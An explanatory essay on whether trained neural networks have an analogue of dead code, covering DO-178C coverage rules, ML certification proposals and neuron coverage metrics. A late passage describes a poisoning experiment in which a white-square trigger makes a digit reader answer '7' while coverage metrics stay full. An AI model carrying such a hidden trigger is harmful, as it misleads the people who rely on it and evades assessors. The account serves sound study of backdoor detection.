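# Whether trained neural networks have an analogue of dead code

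## Dead code, deactivated code and the tests that find them

Dead code is part of a computer program that can never run and serves no requirement. In most software it is clutter, but developers of aircraft software have to look for it before a regulator will approve their product. They usually run tests based on the requirements and then check which parts of the program the tests never reached. A trained neural network is also a program, but its behaviour comes from a large set of numbers that an automatic procedure has adjusted. A common argument is that a search for dead code would therefore find nothing. Whether that is right depends on what the search does in ordinary software and why developers do it.

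### Three kinds of code that does not run, or should not

The rules come from DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. Developers assign each piece of software a level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Regulators expect more evidence for higher levels.

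*Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2022) quotes the standard's glossary, which defines dead code as executable code or data that is present through a development error, traces to no requirement, and "cannot be executed (code) or used (data)" in any configuration in which the system will operate. Because the definition includes data, a table of numbers that no instruction can ever use can be dead code, as an unreachable instruction can. A neural network could therefore have dead code even though it consists of numbers and not instructions.

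The 2011 revision added a broader term, extraneous code. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, describes it as all code or data present because of an error, whether or not it can run. Dead code is the part that cannot run.

Deactivated code, by contrast, is there on purpose. Keaton (2010), in *Proposed revision of "6.26 Dead and Deactivated Code"*, quotes the older DO-178B definition, which covers code that either is never intended to run, such as an unused part of a component taken from an earlier project, or runs only in some configurations, for instance when a technician sets a hardware pin. According to Pothon, DO-178C makes explicit that such code traces to requirements. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) notes in its *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) that the revision corrected "numerous misconceptions" about deactivated code and added a list of things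 that engineers often mistake for dead code.

### A program with two lines that never run

The program below decides whether to warn a pilot that the aircraft is low and its landing gear is still up. It has three requirements. The warning must be on when the aircraft is below 500 feet with the gear up. It must be off otherwise. On aircraft with a voice unit, the program must also pass the warning to that unit. This aircraft has no voice unit, so `VOICE_FITTED` is false.

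```
 1  constant OLD_LIMIT = 800
 2  warn := false
 3  if height < 500 and gear_up then
 4      warn := true
 5  end if
 6  if warn and height > 1000 then
 7      warn := false
 8  end if
 9  if VOICE_FITTED then
10      speak(warn)
11  end if
```

Line 7 can never run, because it runs only if the warning is on above 1,000 feet, and the program turns the warning on only below 500 feet. Suppose an earlier version carried the warning over from one run to the next and needed lines 6 to 8 to cancel it, and whoever later added line 2 forgot to remove them. Line 7 is then dead code. The constant on line 1 is also dead code, left over from when the limit was 800 feet, because nothing reads it. Line 6 runs every time but serves no requirement, so it is extraneous but not dead. Line 10 is deactivated code.

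A tester working from the requirements might write three tests: 300 feet with the gear up (warning on), 300 feet with the gear down (off), and 2,000 feet with the gear up (off). The program passes all three, but none of them executes line 7 or line 10, nor would any other test of this aircraft's requirements.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the three measures that developers use under the standard. The tutorial was written for the earlier DO-178B, but the measures are the same except that the strictest one has been loosened slightly.

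Statement coverage, which levels A to C require, is the share of executable statements that the tests run. The program has seven (lines 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10), and the tests run five. The first test alone runs all five, which shows how weak this measure is. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" on line 3, that test would still pass and coverage would stay the same.

Decision coverage, required at levels A and B, means that the tests make every decision come out both true and false. Lines 3, 6 and 9 hold one decision each, so there are six possible outcomes. The tests produce four of them, because the decisions on lines 6 and 9 always come out false. The first two tests produce both outcomes for line 3, but they would not catch the mistake if a programmer had forgotten about height and written "if gear_up".

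Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, closes that gap, and only level A requires it. Testers must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. On line 3, the first and second tests differ only in the gear, and the first and third differ only in the height. The warning changes in both cases, and all three tests are now necessary. A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests under MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a survey of the software in five avionics units that found two decisions with 36 or more conditions. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

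None of the three measures detects the constant on line 1, because it is neither a statement nor a decision. The measures track control flow, and Hayhurst and colleagues point out that DO-178B's coverage objectives include no explicit criterion for data flow. The definition of dead code therefore covers more than developers can find with the measure they mainly rely on.

If tests of the whole system, using inputs it can really receive, reach every statement, then the program has no unreachable statements. Bagnara and colleagues stress the value of this result, since no algorithm that only inspects a program can determine in every case whether a line is reachable. Coverage below 100% proves much less, because an unexecuted line may only mean that the tests are incomplete, as AdaCore, a maker of programming tools, notes in *Detecting Unreachable Code and Dead Code*.

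Outside aviation, the terms differ. MISRA C, a widely used rulebook for the C language, uses "dead code" only for operations that run but could be deleted without changing the program's behaviour. Line 6 would qualify. Bagnara and colleagues prefer "effectless code" for this, and they argue that nobody can in practice prove a program free of it. The proof would require deleting every combination of operations in turn and showing that each deletion changes the behaviour for at least one input, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the program. NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* counts code that never runs as dead, along with unused results and unused configuration settings.

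### What a gap can mean

When coverage falls short, someone has to find out why. NASA's *SWE-189*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, lists four possible findings. Applied to the landing-gear program, with the actions that follow, they are:

| Finding | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | A useful line that rejects impossible height readings, which no requirement mentions | Write the requirement, then a test for it |
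| Missing test | Line 4, if the tester had forgotten the case of 300 feet with the gear up | Add the test |
| Dead or extraneous code | Line 7 | Remove it |
| Deactivated code | Line 10 | Keep it, and show that it cannot switch on by accident |

Any new test has to come from a requirement. Hayhurst and colleagues quote official guidance that rules out reaching full coverage by reading line 7 and inventing values that force it to run. A tester who starts from the code tends to accept whatever it does as correct, and will never notice a requirement that the programmer failed to implement.

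Pothon explains that developers may leave extraneous code in the source text only if they can show that it is absent from the executable program and have procedures to keep it out of later releases. This could apply to line 7, because compilers may remove unreachable code, though they don't have to. NASA's handbook is less strict and accepts that a project may leave dead code in place and untested, provided that the code does not run accidentally.

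DO-178C requires developers to design a mechanism that keeps deactivated code from running and to build the code itself to the same standard as the rest, with some relief if no configuration will ever use it. NASA's handbook describes deactivated code as untraceable to the requirements "for the current system", which seems to contradict DO-178C, where it does trace to requirements. They may both be right, because a requirement can exist but concern a different system, as line 10 of the voice unit has a requirement that concerns other aircraft.

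### Why anyone looks

One reason is that unused code may run after all. NASA's *Dead Code Exclusion* describes supposedly unreachable code as a residual risk for this reason. If a later engineer raises the limit on line 3 from 500 to 1,500 feet, line 7 becomes reachable even though nobody changed it, and the program now silences every warning between 1,000 and 1,500 feet. Bagnara and colleagues add that an attacker who has found some other weakness could steer the program into code it would never reach by itself.

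The brokerage firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million this way on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the facts in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. Knight's order router, which sent customers' orders to the exchanges in smaller pieces, contained a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the router, where a flag on an incoming order could still call it. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending these smaller orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg.

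In July 2012 the firm installed new code meant to replace Power Peg, reusing its flag, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. On the morning of 1 August, orders with the flag reached that server and started Power Peg, which no longer had any check for when to stop. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them.

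Power Peg was not dead code as DO-178C defines it, because it could run. It was closer to deactivated code with nothing to stop it from running or, after nine years in which nobody wanted it, to extraneous code. A coverage check on the 2012 version would not have helped, because Power Peg remained only in the old copy on the eighth server. Removing it, the step that should follow such a check, would have helped at any time after 2003. The SEC faulted Knight, among other things, for lacking controls to prevent the activation of code it no longer meant to use but had left on its servers.

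The other reason for the check is that uncovered code may implement a function nobody asked for. Suppose a programmer, tired of the alarm during bench tests, added a line that turns the warning off whenever the height reads exactly 777 feet, and the limit on line 3 is now 1,500. The added line is reachable and would do harm in flight. No requirement mentions 777 feet, so someone writing tests from the requirements would have no reason to try that height. The coverage report would still list the line as never executed, and someone would have to explain it.

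DO-178B's structural coverage requirement is meant to catch cases like this. According to official guidance reproduced by Hayhurst and colleagues, tests based on requirements can show that the intended functions work but cannot rule out unintended ones, and structural coverage was a technically feasible way to fill the gap. The guidance claims only "a greater level of confidence", not proof. The method works only if the unwanted function has its own line or branch. If the programmer had instead worked the exception at 777 feet into the arithmetic of a formula that every test runs, coverage would be complete without revealing the exception.

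### The same warning from a neural network

A neural network can do the job of lines 2 to 5. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes several numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The most common function is ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

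The network here has two inputs: *g*, which is 1 with the gear up and 0 with it down, and *h*, the height in thousands of feet. Three ReLU neurons feed a single output neuron, which simply adds, and the warning is on when the output is positive. (Neurons usually add a constant, the bias, to their sums as well. Here every bias is zero.) For the first test, 300 feet with the gear up, *g* is 1 and *h* is 0.3:

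| Neuron | Weight on *g* | Weight on *h* | Sum | After ReLU | Weight to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −0.7 | 0 | −1.5 |

The output is 1.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 1.3 − 1.5 × 0 = 0.4, so the warning comes on. This calculation from inputs to output is called a forward pass. The second test gives −0.6 and the third −3, so the warning stays off in both. The network is right for every height because its output always equals *g* − 2*h*, which is positive only when the gear is up and the height is below 500 feet.

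The 500-foot limit is a number on line 3 of the written program, but it is hard to locate in the network because it depends on several weights together. Changing the first output weight from 1.5 to 1.2 lowers the limit to about 412 feet, and changing the second from −0.5 to −0.6 instead lowers it to about 429. The same weights also keep the warning off when the gear is down.

These nine weights are hand-picked to make the arithmetic easy. Normally, a training algorithm sets the weights. It runs the network on many examples, compares the network's outputs with the right answers, and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the error. Engineers choose the examples, the layout of the layers and the algorithm, but not the values of the weights.

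### The argument that the check has no counterpart

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, examined DO-178C's objectives for such networks. They conclude that mapping individual weights to functions is practically impossible, and that coverage of a network's code is easy to achieve but reveals little, because the code is simple and the weights determine the behaviour. They also considered treating the weights as a parameter data item, the standard's term for a file of settings that changes what a program does. Developers would then have to verify all the behaviour the file produces, which is practical for a small table of settings but which they judge impossible for a large network. They do find a route to approval for level D, where the standard requires no structural coverage.

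Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs as follows:

1. Coverage can expose unwanted code because a function in ordinary software has statements of its own, which some inputs reach and others do not.
2. A network's functions have no statements of their own. Every input goes through the same multiplications and additions, and a single arbitrary input can cover all the code.
3. Checking weights instead of statements does not help. Every weight takes part in every output, so any test at all exercises all of them.
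4. Nor can anyone sort the weights by purpose, because each one serves many functions at once. No weight belongs to one requirement, and taking out a function that nobody wanted would damage others that somebody did.
5. Developers therefore cannot find a part of the network that never runs, or a part that runs without a requirement behind it. A network could pass every test with full coverage and still contain the equivalent of the line about 777 feet.

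## What code coverage and neuron coverage show about a network

A single arbitrary input can cover all the code that runs a network, as a short listing shows. Because this coverage reveals nothing about the weights, researchers have proposed measures that count neurons instead of statements.

### One input covers the code

The landing-gear network needs a program to carry out its arithmetic. Put the six weights between the inputs and the three neurons in a table W1, and the three weights to the output in a table W2. The program is then:

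```
1  load W1 and W2 from the weights file
2  hidden := max(0, W1 × input)
3  output := W2 × hidden
4  warn := output > 0
```

On line 2, the matrix multiplication `W1 × input` computes the weighted sums of all three neurons in one step, and `max` applies ReLU to each of them. Nothing here branches, so any input runs all four lines, whether it is the test at 300 feet with the gear up or a random pair of numbers. A second test in which the warning stays off gives the other outcome of the comparison on line 4, so two tests also achieve decision coverage. A network with a million weights needs larger tables but hardly any more lines.

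The result depends a little on how the programmer writes `max`, which contains a choice between keeping the sum and replacing it with zero. If all neurons share one branch for this, the first test takes both sides of it, because neurons 1 and 2 have positive sums and neuron 3 has a negative one. But a programmer could also write out each neuron separately. For neuron 2 that gives:

```
z2 := g + h
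if z2 < 0 then
    z2 := 0
end if
```

The line `z2 := 0` can never run, since neither the gear signal nor a height above ground is ever negative. A coverage report would now list that line as unexecuted, although the network computes exactly what it did before. Code coverage of a network is uninformative partly because programmers normally write one line of code for thousands of neurons.

The claim that a single input can cover all of a network's code goes back to *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017). They tested fifteen networks that classified handwritten digits, photographs, PDF files and Android apps, or steered a car from video. They write that one random input achieved 100% code coverage for most of these systems, but their published measurements use ten random inputs per network. Those ten inputs covered every line of the Python code in all fifteen cases and, by their measure,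 activated between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons.

### Dead code around the network

The four lines depend on other software, such as matrix multiplication libraries and hardware drivers. That software can contain dead code like any other program, and Dmitriev and colleagues leave it to DO-178C as written.

Libraries serve many programs, and each program may need only part of them. *MergeShuffle* (2026), which presents a tool for rebuilding shared libraries, gives the example of the web server Nginx, whose libraries are three times as large as the server program itself. It adds that debloating tools, which remove unused code, typically ignore libraries. *SoK* (2024), a survey of debloating, cites a study of machine-learning software called *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable*.

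Suppose the library behind line 2 also contains functions for types of layer that the landing-gear network does not have. These functions are deactivated code, and the ordinary check works for them. But if developers removed every unnecessary instruction from the library, the weights file would not change, and any unwanted function in that file would remain.

### What the weights count as

Under DO-178C, developers have to classify a network's weights. Dmitriev and colleagues reject treating them as a parameter data item, which would be feasible only for a network as small as the landing-gear one. They propose instead to treat the trained network as the software's low-level requirements. High-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them. A trained network is that detailed, since it is a list of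 multiplications and additions. The idea comes from model-based development, in which engineers build a model of the system and derive the code from it.

Under this choice, any unwanted function in the weights becomes part of the low-level requirements, so code that implements it faithfully is correct. A test that compares the code with the network can therefore confirm the arithmetic but cannot expose the unwanted function. To find it, developers would have to compare the network with the written requirements above it, but they cannot trace parts of the network to particular requirements or show that their tests cover what the network specifies. Level D does not require either step. Dmitriev and colleagues accept that developers would need additional activities, beyond code coverage, to detect unintended functions.

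Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, agree that the weights cannot be traced but respond differently. Under DO-178C, developers must trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of those lines and their results, which is how they know they have no extraneous code. A weight, however, gets its value from training data, so linking it to a requirement would mean first linking the data. Durand and colleagues treat the network somewhat like a piece of hardware, without looking inside it. They estimate how often it fails across the conditions in which it will operate and compare the estimate with an allowed rate. In their example, a system may miss a runway at most once in 10,000 approaches.

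A failure rate is a reasonable measure of mistakes that occur more or less at random, but it is much weaker for something like the exception at 777 feet. That exact reading is so rare that a sample of flights may not include it, and even the true failure rate could be within the allowed limit. The aircraft would still have a function that nobody asked for, and someone who knew about it could trigger it by waiting for the right height or falsifying the reading.

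### A sign reader with two networks

The route to level D is not enough for level C, which also requires statement coverage and traceable low-level requirements. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) tried to reach level C through the design of the system. Their system uses a camera to read airport signs while an aircraft taxis, and could alert the crew or apply the brakes if the aircraft is about to pass a holding position without clearance.

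Two networks read each sign independently. Different people built them, and they have different designs, run in different programming languages, and learned from images from different flight simulators. A monitor, which is ordinary software, compares the results and passes on the first network's answer only if both networks report the same kind of sign in roughly the same place. The places match if the area shared by the two networks' boxes is at least 32% of the total area the boxes cover. Dmitriev and colleagues chose that figure so the system would answer more than 95% of the time. They argue that each network needs to meet only level D for the whole system to meet level C, because an error has to occur in both networks to get past the monitor.

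They examined 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. By their count, they met 14 directly, covered 4 by testing the network models instead of the final executable code, and justified 5 by the architecture, meaning the two networks and the monitor. Their detailed list credits the architecture with only four:

- identifying low-level requirements that do not come from a higher one
- tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones
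- covering the low-level requirements with tests
- covering the statements of the code with tests

The remaining objective concerns how components pass data and control to one another. According to the list, ordinary methods could meet it, but the study did not include that work. Dmitriev and colleagues also note that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2023 guidance on machine learning has no objective corresponding to either kind of test coverage.

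The architecture therefore substitutes for the objectives that would lead developers to unwanted code, but it does not identify unwanted functions. If one network misreads any sign with a certain mark and the other does not, the monitor blocks the answer, but the unwanted function stays in the network. If both networks have the function, the monitor lets the wrong answer through. Separate training images make that less likely, although the requirements call for images from the same three airports.

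One part of the method restores something like the ordinary check. The researchers tagged each training image with the written requirements it serves, so they could count 228 images in fair weather and 48 in snow. If a required condition had no images, they would see this from the count and know what to add. The tags let them trace the training data to the requirements, but not the weights learned from that data.

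### Measures that count neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage because code coverage had proved useless for networks. They compare a network to a program with a bug in a branch that runs only for one particular number, which random tests will almost never hit. An image classifier might likewise mistake a face for a car only when the neurons that respond to noses and to the colour red are both highly active, as they might be for a clown, and few test images show clowns. They treat a neuron whose output is zero like a statement that did not run, since it has no influence on the neurons after it. They concede that researchers cannot always match a neuron to a single property such as a nose or a colour.

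Write *a*(*n*, *x*) for the output of neuron *n* on input *x*, and *N* for the number of neurons. The tester chooses a threshold *t*, for example zero. Then:

**Neuron coverage** = (number of neurons with *a*(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one test *x*) / *N*

(The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all" tests in place of "for at least one", which fits neither the explanation next to it nor the results.) In the landing-gear network, the first test activates neurons 1 and 2 and the second activates neurons 2 and 3, so the two tests reach 100% neuron coverage. They would still reach 100% and pass if the first output weight were 1.2 instead of 1.5, which would make the warning begin at about 412 feet instead of 500.

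Later measures divide each neuron's output more finely. Ma and colleagues introduced several of them in a system called DeepGauge. The tester first runs the training data through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest output, then splits the range between them into *k* equal sections:

**k-multisection coverage** = (number of sections that at least one test reaches, over all neurons) / (*k* × *N*)

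If the training examples for the landing-gear network ran from the ground to 10,000 feet, the output of neuron 2 would range from 0 to 11. If that range were divided into ten sections, the outputs from the three tests (1.3, 0.3 and 3) would fall into three of them.

Boundary coverage counts outputs beyond the recorded range:

**Neuron boundary coverage** = (number of neurons that a test pushes above their highest recorded output + number that a test pushes below their lowest) / (2 × *N*)

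A flight at 12,000 feet with the gear up would raise neuron 2's output to 13 and cover its upper boundary. No test can cover its lower boundary, because the lowest recorded output is zero and ReLU never outputs a negative number. A variant called strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper boundaries.

In *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Sun, Huang and colleagues adapted MC/DC. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. For a neuron *i* and a neuron *j* in the next layer, two tests achieve sign-sign coverage of the pair if all of the following hold:

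- neuron *i* has a negative sum in one test and not in the other
- no other neuron in the same layer changes in this way
- neuron *j* does change in this way

The score is the share of all such pairs that the tests cover. Three variants replace the change of sign with a large change in value for neuron *i*, neuron *j* or both. The tester decides what counts as large. For example, value-sign coverage requires a large change in the value of *i* that changes the sign of *j* while every neuron in *i*'s layer keeps its sign.

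The three tests that give full MC/DC on line 3 of the written program give no sign-sign coverage in the network. Neurons 1 and 3 compute *g* − *h* and *h* − *g*, so unless the difference is exactly zero, one turns on when the other turns off, and neither can change alone. Neuron 2 never changes sign. No neuron switches on or off at the 500-foot limit. When the aircraft climbs from 300 to 600 feet with the gear up, the warning turns off, but neurons 1 and 2 are active and neuron 3 is inactive at both heights. Value-sign coverage can capture this change.

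Sun and colleagues calculated test inputs that covered between 86.7% and 100% of the pairs in ten small digit-reading networks. Ordinary test sets cover far fewer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports the coverage that standard test data achieve on several networks, including LeNet-5, which reads digits, ResNet20, which classifies small photographs, and TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centre line of a runway.

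| Coverage (%) | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron, threshold 0 | 96.1 | 100.0 | 67.7 |
| Neuron, threshold 0.75 | 67.1 | 14.0 | 52.9 |
| k-multisection, *k* = 1,000 | 59.1 | 71.2 | 43.5 |
| Neuron boundary | 0.6 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Sign-sign | 10.6 | 24.7 | 27.6 |
| Value-value | 15.2 | 99.6 | 46.9 |

The same tests cover either all of ResNet20's neurons or one in seven, depending on the threshold. No requirement specifies the right threshold. Statement coverage doesn't need one, because a statement either runs or does not.

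### Whether higher coverage means better tests

Neuron coverage reflects some differences between inputs. Pei and colleagues compared pairs of digit images in a network with 268 neurons, about 84 of which were active on a typical image. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for images of different digits. They also used neuron coverage to guide a search for images on which similar networks disagree. In one run, using coverage made the images more varied but reduced the disagreements found from 871 to 776. They regard the greater variety as the real benefit, since many near-identical images can expose the same fault.

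Others suspected that the search, not the coverage, was responsible for the faults found. Networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, often invisible changes that cause a wrong answer. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports that these examples occur throughout the finely divided space that the coverage measures define, while natural inputs are sparse there. If so, a method that searches for adversarial examples will find them whether or not coverage is high. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports only a limited correlation between the two.

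The largest of these experiments is the one by Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard methods for producing adversarial examples and added a term that rewards activity spread evenly over the neurons, which raises coverage. With eight networks they generated 2,095 test suites containing more than 200,000 images. They then checked whether suites with higher neuron coverage were better in three respects, and obtained 64 results for each:

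| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds more defects (successful attacks) | 2 | 33 |
| Contains more natural images | 1 | 44 |
| Produces a more even spread of answers | 3 | 21 |

Raising neuron coverage tended to make the tests worse. The images became less realistic, and the changes pushed the networks towards answers that activate more neurons anyway. Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that testers should not make neuron coverage their goal, but they do not conclude that it is useless. They mention similar doubts in research on ordinary software, where code coverage may not correlate with finding defects either.

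Usman and colleagues found another weakness when they varied the number of different digits in a set of 800 test images. Neuron coverage with a threshold of zero was 100% even when every image showed the same digit, while sign-sign coverage was 0% even when all ten digits appeared. Most of the other measures rose with the number of digits.

Researchers still draw the analogy between code coverage and neuron coverage. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) reasons that covering more statements makes testers more likely to find a problem, and that neuron activity should play the same role for networks. Yuan and colleagues moved further from the analogy in 2023 when they proposed neural coverage (NLC), which has no thresholds or sections. It measures how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons vary over the tests, and how they vary together.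 For a single neuron, it is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC, which is based on variance, does not qualify as a coverage measure. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with the values 5 and −5 lower it to 62.5, although extra tests cannot undo what earlier tests have exercised. Yuan and colleagues had suggested counting a test only if it raises the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In this example, the score ends at 62.5 if the tests with 5 and −5 come first and at 100 if they come last. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing only the order reduced the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to tell when testing is complete.

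### What an assessor could do with a gap

Most of these experiments test whether a higher score means better tests. DO-178C uses coverage differently. An assessor looks at each statement that the tests missed and asks for an explanation, and this is useful even if the percentage predicts nothing. The measures for networks leave gaps of very different kinds:

| Measure | What a gap consists of | Possible response |
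|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | A neuron that never exceeded the threshold | Look for an input that activates it, or consider removing it |
| k-multisection coverage | A band of output values that no test produced | Add tests, but there is no separate part to remove |
| Boundary coverage | A neuron that no test pushed outside its recorded range | Usually none, because staying within the range is normal |
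| Sign-sign coverage | A pair of neurons that no two tests linked | Look for two such tests, which may not exist |
| NLC | No individual gaps, only a score | None |

Only neuron coverage identifies something that resembles an unexecuted line. Usman and colleagues show a small network in which one neuron was never active during testing. They suggest that either the network does not need the neuron and developers can remove it, or the tests were inadequate. An assessor who finds an unexecuted line in ordinary code would consider the same two possibilities, but could also read the line and look for the requirement behind it. Line 7 of the landing-gear program, for example, plainly cancels a warning. For a neuron that has never been active, the assessor has a list of weights to read and usually cannot trace the neuron to a requirement.

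Adding a test is also harder to justify for a network than for code. *DeepXplore* describes a method that picks an inactive neuron and gradually changes an image to raise that neuron's output. Aviation guidance rules out the equivalent for code. The method does not give the correct answer for the new image, so Pei and colleagues compare several networks and treat a disagreement as a probable error.

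This method reached 100% neuron coverage for every network within 200 seconds, starting from no more than 35 images or files. For the image networks, that figure excludes the fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from all neurons of the previous layer, because some neurons there were very hard to activate. An assessor of aircraft software could not accept a coverage figure that excludes the lines of code that are hardest to reach, since those are the most likely to be dead.

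Removing a neuron that no test activated is safe only if it would stay inactive on every input the system can receive, and no set of tests can establish that. An assessor can therefore use a gap in neuron coverage to decide which neuron to investigate, but the gap doesn't yet justify removing it.

The opposite case, in which a network has an unwanted function but no gap, is more serious. Usman and colleagues trained a digit reader on 60,000 images, after adding a small white square to the bottom right corner of 600 of them. The square made the network answer "7", whatever the digit was. The network was right on 98.6% of test images without the square but only 10.4% with it, which is roughly how a network that always answers "7" would score. Much like the exception at 777 feet, this is an unwanted function with a trigger that no requirement mentions.

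They then tested the network with 1,000 ordinary images, none of which had the square. Neuron coverage with a threshold of zero and value-value coverage were both already 100%, so an assessor would have had no gaps in coverage to explain. When the researchers replaced up to a tenth of the images with altered ones, no version of neuron coverage or MC/DC clearly distinguished the altered sets from the original, and some scores fell.

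Multisection and boundary coverage did rise. With ordinary images, hardly any neuron left its recorded range. When the set included 100 altered images, one neuron left its range on about 65 inputs. This could be a useful warning when the network is in use, but it appeared during testing only because the researchers already knew about the square and had put it in the images.

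## How many weights and neurons take part in one output

The argument that dead code has no counterpart in a network includes the claim that every weight takes part in every output, so any test exercises all of them. This is true in the sense that a computer running the landing-gear network multiplies something by each of the nine weights, whatever the height and the position of the gear. That doesn't show that each weight influences the result, but for a small network we can check this with a little calculus.

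### When a weight makes no difference

Take a network with one layer of ReLU neurons and a single output. Write *x*(*i*) for input *i*, *w*(*j*, *i*) for the weight on that input in neuron *j*, and *v*(*j*) for the weight from neuron *j* to the output. Then:

*z*(*j*) = *w*(*j*, 1) × *x*(1) + *w*(*j*, 2) × *x*(2) + …

output = *v*(1) × max(0, *z*(1)) + *v*(2) × max(0, *z*(2)) + …

The derivative of the output with respect to a weight is the rate at which the output changes when that weight changes slightly. There are two cases:

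- For the weight out of neuron *j*, the derivative is max(0, *z*(*j*)).
- For the weight into neuron *j* on input *i*, it is *v*(*j*) × *x*(*i*) if *z*(*j*) is positive, and 0 if *z*(*j*) is negative.

A weight therefore has no effect when its neuron is off, and a weight into a neuron also has none when its input is zero. These are the derivatives for the three tests of the landing-gear network:

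| Weight | 300 feet, gear up | 300 feet, gear down | 2,000 feet, gear up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1, on *g* | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 1, on *h* | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 1, to output | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2, on *g* | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 2, on *h* | −0.15 | −0.15 | −1 |
| Neuron 2, to output | 1.3 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Neuron 3, on *g* | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Neuron 3, on *h* | 0 | −0.45 | −3 |
| Neuron 3, to output | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

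Six of the nine weights affect the output in the first test, four in the second and six in the third. No input can make more than six weights affect the output, because neurons 1 and 3 are never active together. The first two tests reach 100% neuron coverage, but neuron 3's weight on *g* affects the output only in the third.

A derivative of zero means only that a small change has no effect. In the first test, neuron 3 is off because *g*, with a weight of −1, outweighs *h*, with a weight of 1. Raising the weight on *g* from −1 to −0.3 changes nothing. Setting that weight to zero makes the sum 0.3, which switches the neuron on, and the output falls from 0.4 to −0.05, so the warning stays off when it should be on. The weight from neuron 3 to the output, by contrast, could be any number in this test, because the network multiplies it by zero.

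The weights into a neuron are thus a little like the condition on line 3 of the written program, which the computer evaluates every time to determine whether to run line 4. The weights out of the neuron are like line 4.

In a network with more layers, a weight can affect the output only through active neurons. Training software can exploit this. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a storage format that keeps only the positive outputs of ReLU neurons and their positions. The derivatives are the same apart from rounding. A small language model trained with the format had a final error of 3.2780, compared with 3.2778 without it.

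### How many neurons are off at once

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, which pass every token through two kinds of layer. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. Feed-forward layers, which usually hold most of the weights, work on one token at a time. They compute a weighted sum for each of thousands of neurons, apply a function such as ReLU to each sum, and combine the results using a second set of weights.

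Zhu and colleagues measured activation sparsity, the share of neurons whose output is zero, in Nemotron-H-8B. The model has about 8.1 billion weights, and its feed-forward layers use the square of ReLU, which is zero whenever ReLU is. On average, 92.73% of the feed-forward outputs were exactly zero. The share hardly varied across 256 batches of text, and the lowest average was 91.76%.

The model's dimensions show what this means for the weights. It has 24 feed-forward layers with 21,504 neurons each, and every neuron has 4,096 weights coming in and 4,096 going out. For a typical token, about 3.9 billion weights, nearly half of the model, therefore belong to neurons that are off. Roughly 2 billion of them lead out of those neurons and could have any value without changing what the layers compute for that token. (The other half of the model consists mostly of attention layers and similar components,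 which the measurement does not cover.)

Training had not rewarded these zeros. Zhu and colleagues also trained a much smaller model themselves. About half of its outputs were zero at the start, as expected from random weights, and the share rose to 82% during training.

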